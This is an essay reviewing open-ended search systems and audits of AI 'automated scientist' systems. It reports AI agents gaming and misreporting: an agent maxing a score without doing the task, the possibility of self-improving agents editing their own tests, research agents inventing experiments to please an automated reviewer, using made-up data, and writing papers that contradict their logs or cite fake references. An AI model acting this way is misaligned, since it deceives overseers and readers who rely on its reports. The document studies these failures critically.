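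How much credit the rules deserve is a separate question. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique also titled *AM*, complained that much AI research consisted of building impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They used AM as their example because its techniques remained obscure despite its performance. Unless we know which parts of the program produced its results, we can't tell whether it discovered numbers itself or its author had steered it to them. Lenat replied that he strongly agreed with their point but wished they had dissected some other program. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it behaved in interesting and novel ways, but a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

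In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave the rules less credit for AM's results. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp and made new concepts by small changes to the code. Because Lisp is a programming language with close ties to mathematics, a changed program often expressed another sensible mathematical idea. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then treating the rest of each list in the same way. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is a large step towards the idea of number. AM therefore used its rules of interest to choose among candidates that often already made sense.

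Lenat and Brown came to this view when they tried to extend AM, which had stalled because it couldn't find powerful new rules of thumb for the new fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to let it explore rules of thumb as it had explored sets, but small changes to the code of a good rule almost always produced a useless one. For Eurisko, AM's successor, Lenat designed a language that spread each rule over dozens of entries, so that small changes usually gave meaningful variants again.

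Eurisko worked in eight fields, and in one of them, designing naval fleets for a war game, it faced a demanding outside check. In 1981 Lenat entered its fleets in a national tournament and won. He put his own share of the credit at about 60%. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that systems like Eurisko depended heavily on their users. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts his objection that the user interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The win showed that the fleets were good, but not how much of the search a person had steered.

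In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM had not fulfilled its promise, since "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Haase's program Cyrano, a rebuilt Eurisko, also got from operations on sets to the concept of number, so at least that part of AM's success could be repeated. AM remains good evidence that rules of interest can lead a program through known mathematics when its candidates are mostly sensible, but not that they lead to new mathematics. AM produced no proofs, so it could not have established any new results.

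### Variety under a fixed score

A language model trained on human code is a source of changes that usually make sense, as Lisp was for AM, but in many more fields. FunSearch combined such a model with an exact test. In its best-known result, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line. The largest such set, called a cap set, known before then had 496 points.

Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's makers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He credited the creativity to hill climbing in the space of programs, or repeatedly building on whatever scores better. Lehman and Stanley expect that strategy to fail on ambitious problems, but it succeeded here with help from an archive, which keeps programs in several separate populations. At intervals, FunSearch clears the weaker half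 of the populations and restarts them with good programs from the others. A different approach can therefore survive for a while without competing against the overall leader, but how long it survives depends on the score.

FunSearch's programs were also easier to learn from than a bare list of points. In a variant of the problem, the researchers noticed that one high-scoring program used only the remainder of a grid position after division by four, so it gave the same priority to any two points that differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates. They confirmed that the set it built had the same symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets and soon found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of cap sets. The evaluator had no test for symmetry, so this stepping stone depended on people noticing it.

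AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, also stores earlier programs and draws on them for new ones. Its makers tested a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time, and it did clearly worse. This is good evidence for keeping intermediate results, but it doesn't show that a search should keep results that score badly, which is the more distinctive claim of open-ended search.

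### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim more directly. Jenny Zhang, who also led the work on OMNI, and her colleagues built a system that rewrites its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on coding tasks instead.

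The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. Only the program changes over the course of the search. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low it scores. This entry rule is a minimal criterion, like the one that keeps robots inside a maze.

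The score matters when the system picks parents. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children receives the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Another solves 30% and has none, which gives 0.119. The third solves 20%, also has none, and gets 0.047. Their chances are about 38%, 45% and 18%, so the agent in the middle is now the likeliest parent.

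The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, only counts an agent's children and doesn't measure whether the agent differs from the others. No model judges whether an agent is interesting. The variety comes from spreading attempts across the archive.

The team ran the system for 80 rounds on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The scores below come from subsets of each.

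| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the improvement was from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the last row as the system without open-ended exploration, and it scores 27 points below the full system on SWE-bench. That system always modifies its latest agent, so it can't return to a better one after a bad change. A greedy search that branches from the best agent fixes this problem and recovers 16.7 of the 27 points. The other 10.3 points are a better estimate of what the full system gains by also branching from weaker agents. On Polyglot, the equivalent figure is eight of 24 points.

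That is still a substantial gain, and the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows how it could arise. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a greedy search would have discarded both. Luck could account for some of the difference, though three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied little, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Higher spending may also account for some of it, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version that always modified the latest agent.

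An agent that improves on a benchmark may only have adapted to that benchmark, so the team also tested the best agents on another benchmark and with other language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. With a newer language model, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19.0%. These gains make sense because many of the changes were generally useful, such as editing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The Polyglot agent's improvements transferred less well to other models, and with two of them it beat the starting agent by only a little over one percentage point.

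In a separate experiment with a different score, one agent reached the maximum without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues treat benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient evidence of progress.

### Successors that change more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its own rules for choosing parents or keeping agents. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rule for admitting agents to the archive but chooses parents by a rule that measures difference directly. It describes each agent by the tasks it solves and defines its novelty as its average distance from the four most similar agents. This is novelty search's formula with a new behaviour descriptor. The system multiplies each agent's score by the square root of its novelty and picks the two agents with the highest results as parents. An agent that solves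 60% of tasks with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so it ranks below one that solves 40% with a novelty of 0.16, which gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The two parents also share their code changes and failure records, so each child can borrow from both. With newer language models than the original experiments used, this system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and a similar number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sharing. The two systems also choose parents differently, so the comparison can't show how much the novelty measure contributed.

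Hyperagents, another successor, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, apply the same idea to the design of optimization algorithms. One agent rewrites the algorithm, while another rewrites both that agent and itself. The system scores each algorithm by how much of the distance to the best possible answer it covers:

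$$\frac{f_0-f_T}{f_0-f^*}.$$

Here $f_0$ is the value at the start, $f_T$ is the best value the algorithm reaches, and $f^*$ is the optimum. Lower values are better. If the search starts at 100, the optimum is 20 and the algorithm gets down to 40, the score is 60/80, or 0.75.

Even a system that can revise how it improves depends on a fixed score, and it may be able to change the code that computes that score. Yu and colleagues count the testing procedure among each project's files, which they describe as editable. Unless something else protects those files, an agent could raise its score by changing the test. An outside check must be one the search cannot rewrite, so a system that may edit every project file needs at least one test kept elsewhere.

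### Problems that somebody else chose

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows how much a system can achieve on problems that people give it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

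About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The checker will catch a sign error that breaks an argument, provided the formal statement matches the paper's. For the other 400 or so papers, readers have to look for mistakes themselves.

This result is evidence against the claim that ambitious goals are best approached by ignoring them. The model had a definite goal for each problem and made progress on hundreds of them. Stanley and Lehman could fairly answer that the stepping stones were already in its training data, which included mathematics that people had developed over centuries, mostly without these problems in mind. If so, the release shows that pursuing a goal directly works once a large archive exists, but it doesn't show how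 to build the archive.

Defenders of novelty and of model judgement also reply, more generally, that neither a proof nor a benchmark can show whether the statement or the tasks were worth working on. OpenAI's model was given a list of problems already judged worthwhile. AM chose its own topics but could not prove anything about them. Fermat comes closer to both choosing worthwhile topics and proving results, because it combines an automatic prover with an evolved measure of interest, though a textbook list shaped that measure.

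A check can also be entirely independent and still leave out something that matters. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned to hold plasma steady with the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor in Switzerland. The first successful version kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed physicists who had thought it impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the researchers never to do it again. The measurement was correct and uninfluenced by anyone's opinion, but it covered only the plasma's stability. The researchers had to retrain the controller without those coils.

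Supporters of an outside check can accept all this, because they claim only that a discovery must pass one, and Dharna and colleagues also ask for human judgement. The reply counts more against the stronger claim that a search should keep only what has passed a strict check. A search that admitted only improvements would have discarded both weak agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage. An archive limited to proved theorems would have excluded Goldbach's conjecture. It therefore seems better to admit finds to the archive under a lenient standard and apply the strict check only when somebody claims a discovery, as long as the archive records which finds have passed it.

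## Does a measure of novelty contain an objective?

Critics of novelty search argue that a designer who drops the objective puts part of it back when choosing the behaviour descriptor. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, which already favours robots that reach new places, including the exit. If they had compared robots by wheel speeds instead, a robot stuck against the first wall could count as new thousands of times by turning its wheels in different rhythms. Two robots that drove almost identically until the last junction, then took different corridors, would count as nearly the same. The maze and the algorithm would be the same, but the score would no longer favour robots that reach new places.

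Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, raise this objection to the method in general. They argue that what the search explores, how varied its results are and how well the best of them perform all depend on the designer's beliefs about behaviour. Lehman and Stanley accept this, writing that a novelty measure, "like the fitness function", must suit the problem. *AI-GAs* (2019), which is favourable to novelty search, describes the idea as defining a space "in which diversity is interesting". Both sides therefore agree that the designer's knowledge enters through the descriptor, but they disagree about how much knowledge this takes and whether it amounts to an objective.

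### Changing the descriptor

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, varied the descriptor in a task simple enough to analyse. Each candidate was a set of four points on a 100 by 100 grid. All four started in one corner and moved at random by up to three squares in each direction, but only the first had to reach the opposite corner. Each version had 70 runs of up to two million evaluations.

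When the descriptor recorded only the first point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When it also recorded two of the three irrelevant points, 21 of the 70 runs failed, and when it recorded all three, 29 failed.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then changed which squares counted as the same behaviour. The grid is symmetrical about the line from start to goal, so a point at (20, 70) is as likely to lead to the goal as one at (70, 20). Treating each such pair as one behaviour cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Pairing squares across the other diagonal gives the same number of behaviours, but only six of 70 runs then reached the goal, because this pairing treats reaching the goal as the same behaviour as staying at the start.

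On this evidence, a good descriptor groups candidates whose descendants are likely to do equally well. But anyone who knew every candidate's prospects would already know the best ones and wouldn't need to search. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. They call it ironic that a method meant to ignore performance relies on knowledge so closely tied to performance.

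Kistemaker and Whiteson also compared two descriptors in robot mazes: the robot's final position, and its position at eight moments. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, the choice made no significant difference. The eight positions were strongly correlated there, which may also explain why using a descriptor of 400 numbers did not hurt Lehman and Stanley's results. Final position worked better in the medium maze, but much worse in a new maze with many narrow corridors, apparently because robots got stuck in the corridors and very different routes ended in nearly the same spot. Kistemaker and Whiteson had assumed that final position was close to ideal because success depended only on it. Since specialists can misjudge the descriptor even for a simulated maze, designers will probably misjudge it for harder problems.

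*When Novelty Is Not Enough*, by Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez (2011), is among the works that *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites for a similar finding. Novelty search can do badly when the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. Cuccu and Gomez proposed mixing the objective back in:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\cdot\text{performance} + w\cdot\text{novelty}.$$

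*NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining novelty search with objective-based search, reports the best results when novelty's share of the weight, $w$, was between 0.4 and 0.9.

### What novelty search tends towards

*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) asserts that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. In the maze, the robot would become equally likely to stop on any patch of floor. This would be useful because a program cannot work backwards from a stopping place to a network that reaches it. It can only pick networks, and most random networks drive the robot into a nearby wall.

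The claim is a model checked against one classic experiment, not a theorem. It requires a bounded space, because sampling evenly from an infinite one is impossible. Mutations must be able to reach every part of that space, and the archive must keep enough old finds to stop familiar regions from counting as new again.

If the claim holds, the chance of hitting a goal on any try is the goal's share of the behaviour space, and the designer sets that share by choosing the descriptor. But a real search may stop long before it approaches this limit. On Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid, the goal is one square in 10,000, so uniform sampling would need 10,000 tries on average. Adding irrelevant points to the descriptor would not change that average, because the first point would still be equally likely to land on any square. With one point in the descriptor, the actual search took about six times as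 long as uniform sampling would. With four, it often failed to find the goal within two million tries.

Novelty search also promotes evolvability, the capacity to produce varied offspring, which may matter more than uniform sampling. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that it does this by favouring candidates that are very mobile in the behaviour space. No designer set evolvability as a target, so this counts against the view that novelty search only returns what its designer put in, but the descriptor still defines what counts as mobile.

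Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, disputes the claim that novelty search has no objective. Individual robots have no target, but in Wiegand's view the search is for a good archive, one that covers the space while keeping its points well apart. In a corridor ten metres long, endpoints stored at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres meet both criteria, since every spot is within a metre of a stored endpoint and the endpoints are at least two metres apart.

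Wiegand tested a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, measuring distances between the candidates themselves instead of their behaviours. By Wiegand's measure, every version with a separate breeding population stopped extending its coverage within 500 generations and only filled in the region it had already covered. The measure is questionable because its estimate of spacing is based on the largest distance between two stored points, while crowding depends on the smallest. Regardless of this experiment, the archive does have something like an objective, because coverage is a fixed quantity that novelty search tends to raise. Coverage is the desired result for somebody who wants a map of possible behaviours, but only a means for somebody who wants a robot to reach the exit.

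A feature space becomes much harder to cover as the number of features grows. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, grew archives by randomly changing stored points and keeping any result far enough from the rest. They measured how much of the space was filled by equal, non-overlapping balls centred on the points. In six dimensions the balls filled about 0.5% of the space, compared with 3.9% for a rectangular lattice, which involves no search, and 37% for the best possible arrangement.

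When a space is too large to cover, what a search finds depends on where it starts, which changes mutation produces easily, and which features contribute most to the distance formula. This fits novelty search's poor results in the hard maze without its outer walls. Designers can shrink the space with a minimal criterion or a shorter descriptor, or mix in the objective as Cuccu and Gomez did, but each option requires them to know more about what they want.

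### Proofs that variety can help

MAP-Elites keeps an explicit objective, and mathematicians can prove more about it. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a search that keeps whichever solutions score best overall. Both searches hold the same number of solutions and mutate them in the same way. The only difference is that MAP-Elites compares a new solution just with the one in its own cell.

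One of their examples, with invented numbers, has 105 northern ports and 195 southern ones, and a ferry route joins every northern port to every southern port. An inspection agency places each of its 105 teams in a different port and wants as many routes as possible to have a team at one end or the other. Putting all the teams in northern ports covers all 20,475 routes, while putting them all in southern ports covers 11,025. The southern plan is a dead end like the one in the maze, because moving one team north lowers the total to 11,011, and the total does not rise above 11,025 until 16 teams have moved.

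Suppose MAP-Elites uses the number of teams as its descriptor and so keeps the best plan found for each number of teams. With one team, a northern port covers 195 routes and a southern port only 105, so MAP-Elites keeps the northern port. Adding northern ports one at a time then leads to the full solution. The plan with ten northern ports covers only 1,950 routes, but MAP-Elites keeps it because it never compares that plan with the southern one.

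Qian and colleagues study problems in which adding an item never hurts but helps less the more items one already has. They prove that on all such problems MAP-Elites reaches at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible score, about 63%, in an expected time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On cases like the ferry example, the other search needs an expected time that grows exponentially to score much more than half the best possible. That expected time depends on extremely rare runs in which copies of the bad plan fill the whole population, so the proof does not show that a typical run gets stuck. Qian and colleagues also prove a similar advantage for MAP-Elites on set cover, the problem of choosing the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every required element.

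The descriptors in these proofs closely suit the problems. A standard method for the first kind of problem adds the most useful item at each step, and using the number of items as the descriptor gives MAP-Elites a cell for every step. Qian and colleagues also describe earlier proofs of this kind. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) used the number of separate pieces as the descriptor when searching for the cheapest network that connects a set of points. For the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable load within a weight limit, another team designed a two-dimensional grid that lets MAP-Elites imitate a known exact method. The proofs confirm that a varied archive can provide stepping stones that a search for the best score would discard. They give much less reason to expect this benefit when nobody knows which features mark progress toward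 a solution.

### Knowing which differences matter

Defenders of novelty search can reply that a descriptor specifies which differences matter, not which outcome the designer wants. Kistemaker and Whiteson themselves say that a designer has to know which features affect success, but not how. Knowing that position matters in a maze is much easier than knowing the route. The same descriptor also works wherever the exit is, whereas an objective based on distance to the exit has to change whenever the exit moves.

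The novelty score also differs from an objective because a behaviour's score falls as the archive fills with similar behaviours, so no behaviour remains the target for long. Pure novelty search is therefore unlike ordinary optimization, even though *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines it as maximising a novelty score. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats this kind of exploration as an engine of evolution that has no objective and works alongside the optimization of fitness.

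The reply holds well for mazes and walking robots, where designers can name a few relevant features. In some tasks the features don't even need to be chosen carefully. Cully and colleagues' maps of gaits were about as useful with randomly chosen features. The reply is weaker for a goal such as a useful scientific theory, because people who cannot say what progress towards one would look like may also be unable to say which differences between theories matter.

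One way to avoid the choice is to use a very general descriptor. Raisbeck and colleagues discuss recording the agent's actions in a fixed set of situations, or the entire contents of the computer's memory. Somebody still has to choose the situations and how much weight each gets, and two agents may count as different because of a situation that neither would ever meet. General descriptors also tend to create very large spaces, where novelty search performs worst. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021), a program learns the space, so nobody has to design it by hand. The designer then influences the space through the training data and the learning method.

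A descriptor therefore commits the designer to less than an objective does, but it is still a guess about what matters. In the maze, the designer can test that guess by checking whether any robot reaches the exit. If none does, the designer has reason to try another descriptor. Without such a test, a search with a poor descriptor can fill its archive with trivial variations and still appear to be doing well.

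Other open-ended systems also combine parts a program can check with choices it cannot check. The table compares five systems described earlier and the AI Scientist, in which language models propose ideas, run experiments, and write and review the papers.

| System | What a program can check | Where the check acts | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Whether a robot reached the exit | Ending the search | Whether the descriptor separates behaviours that matter |
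| MAP-Elites | Performance, such as walking speed | Competition within each cell | Whether the features and the performance measure were good choices |
| POET | An agent's score on a course | Admitting courses, training and transferring agents | Whether the courses are worth crossing |
| OMNI | Whether the agent completed a task | Rewarding the agent and measuring its learning progress | Whether the model is right about which tasks are interesting |
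| Darwin Gödel Machine | The share of coding tasks an agent solves | Choosing parents | Whether a higher score reflects wider ability |
| AI Scientist | Whether the code runs, and the results it measures | Running experiments | Whether the idea is new, the paper's conclusions are sound and the result matters |

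## Do the papers of automated scientists hold up?

More of the AI Scientist's work goes unchecked than that of the other systems in the table, because it produces papers and readers also have to trust that the reported experiments took place.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers released the first version of this *automated scientist* in 2024. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes that version and a more independent successor, both of which do research on machine learning.

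### From idea to paper

The 2024 version starts from a template, a working program, written by a person, that trains a small model on a standard dataset such as the works of Shakespeare. A language model proposes research ideas as variations on those already in an archive. The prompt describes it as an ambitious doctoral student who wants to publish. For each idea, the model writes a hypothesis and a plan for experiments, and scores the idea out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In the *novelty check* that follows, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds, and the system discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

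The system then plans up to five experiments. A coding assistant edits the template, and the system runs the edited code. If the program crashes, the assistant receives the error message and can try up to four more times. The system records every outcome in a journal and later uses it to write the paper section by section. As it writes, it searches the database again for works to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and combines them into a verdict.

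The later version needs no template. It starts from proposals that resemble paper abstracts, writes its own code, and searches a tree of experiments in four stages. It first looks for a working prototype, then tunes the settings until training is stable on at least two datasets, carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see what each contributes.

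Suppose four experiments in the third stage have finished. One crashed, so the system marks it as buggy and may choose it for repair. Another ran, but its plot has no labels. A model that reads images detects the problem, and the system marks this experiment as buggy too. The other two ran cleanly. A language model compares their measurements, training curves and plots and selects the better one, which the system builds on. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next stage. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

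The only outside checks in this process are whether the code runs and what accuracy it measures. Models judge whether an idea resembles earlier work, choose which experiments to continue, interpret the results and assess the paper's quality. The literature database is independent of the system, but a model writes the queries and judges the matches. Even if the code runs, it may test something other than the idea in the paper.

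### The workshop test

In early 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the later version to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

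The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

People had chosen the three papers by filtering the system's output at every stage, and one of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at greater cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to pick them out, and the people who did the filtering supplied a check that the system lacks.

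In the published description, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. That model came out in May 2025, after the workshop, so the submitted papers must have relied on an older one. Yamada and colleagues find that newer models produce better papers. This is plausible, but they base it on scores from their automated reviewer.

Another system, Zochi, later had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language. But Zochi is not fully automated, because human experts have to verify its output at three points before it can continue (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*).

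### Failures that the paper does not show

An early audit of the 2024 AI Scientist found fairly crude faults. Coding errors stopped five of the 12 proposed experiments, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, according to the summary in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Luo and colleagues looked for subtler failures in the later AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, a system that divides research among several specialised agents. They invented a new task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether the row is accepted. The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from examples. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they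 could design a separate test for each kind of failure.

In one trap, the researchers asked each system to choose four test problems from 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, listed under random names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly when it was given only the names. When it was also given the best earlier accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, the easiest group's share of its choices rose from 18% to 47%.

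To check whether the systems trained on the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would get the flipped labels wrong and score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system had looked at the test answers. But in five of 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and reported accuracies of up to 100%. Its papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it.

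Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the more flattering of two accuracy measures, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which one the instructions listed first.

The systems failed most clearly at choosing which result to report. Researchers should choose between versions of a method by their results on training and validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If they pick the version with the best test score, that score is probably too high, because some versions score well by luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data. In one condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other, they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best one. Each row of the table covers 200 trials.

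| System | Test scores | Chose the best candidate | Chose the worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Same order | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Same order | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |

A sound selection step would have made the same choices in both conditions. Accuracy on the test data was an outside check, but it stopped being a fair test of the result once the systems used it to steer the search.

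A finished paper shows one method and its score, but not the candidates that were rejected. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, to look for the failures. For each kind of failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its accuracy at detecting training on test data rose from 46% to 80%. Luo and colleagues published a revised version of the study in October 2026, and Liu and colleagues report overall accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5% for that version.

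Logs and code help a great deal, but they did not make the audit reliable. In the 2025 version, the model with full access still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the failure and missed 22% of those with it. The systems had also produced too few failures of some kinds, so the researchers planted them, changing the code and the logs to match. Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones.

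### Inventing what the reviewer asks for

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built on the later AI Scientist but gave their system a narrower task. It receives a published paper with its code and tries to improve on the method, as a new student in a laboratory might. Claude Sonnet 4, working as a coding agent, wrote both the programs and the papers.

The system started from three published papers, and about one idea in ten worked. It wrote 18 papers, and the team picked the best one for each starting paper. An automated reviewer gave these three an average of 5.75 out of ten, while the averages for five other systems ranged from 2.75 to 4.50.

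The team then compared the three papers with the code and the results. They found no citations of nonexistent works and no methods that trained on the test data. But at least two papers described additional experiments that were never run, although the instructions forbade this. The made-up experiments were in side analyses rather than the main results, so even a careful reader could easily miss them.

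Miyai and colleagues had seen during development how such invented results can arise. Their system revises its drafts using feedback from an automated reviewer. When a review listed too few ablations as a weakness, the writing agent often made some up, and the score improved. The reviewer had access only to the text, which can read the same whether or not an experiment was run. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a detailed, well-organised summary of the real results helped more but didn't end the problem.

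Another error affected a real measurement. One of the starting papers is about detecting images that belong to none of the known classes. The field's standard test program processes images in batches, each containing only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted an image's score using statistics of its batch. Those statistics reveal which kind of batch it is, so accuracy rose, but the gain would probably vanish if the images were mixed. The code ran and the program computed the accuracy correctly, so recognising the gain as false required knowledge of how the test worked.

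### Audits from 2026

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six systems the outlines of eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and had them do the research and write it up. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which were old models by then. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37. Three experienced people then reviewed each of the ten. Most of their scores were on the side of rejection, and 59% of their reviews reported invented or unsupported claims.

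Even that figure may be too low. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, cannot run experiments, so any experimental result in its papers is made up. Yet only 33% of the reviews of its papers reported invented or unsupported claims, the lowest rate of any system that had papers accepted. The rates for the others ranged from 59% to 100%. The sample is small, but it suggests that people working from a manuscript have some of the same trouble as the model in Luo and colleagues' study.

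Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested newer models, from early 2026, and looked at the files. They gave three coding agents brief guidelines and 13 computer science topics. Each agent attempted each topic three times, and the resulting 117 papers cost about $9 each.

An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of ten, about the same as the 5.42 it gave to a typical human submission to ICLR 2025. The agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and the average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86. Some of that drop may reflect the change of reviewer. Better evidence comes from a manual inspection, in which two of the researchers compared each paper with its files and checked whether its references existed. The table shows the share of papers with each problem.

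| Agent | Paper contradicts its files | Fake or wrong references | Too little experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Codex was by far the most honest but attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and presented many of its papers as pilot studies. More computing power did not improve its papers. With eight newer processors instead of one, its average score on the topics that needed them fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. Still, the large differences between agents of about the same age suggest that fabrication in automated research is avoidable.

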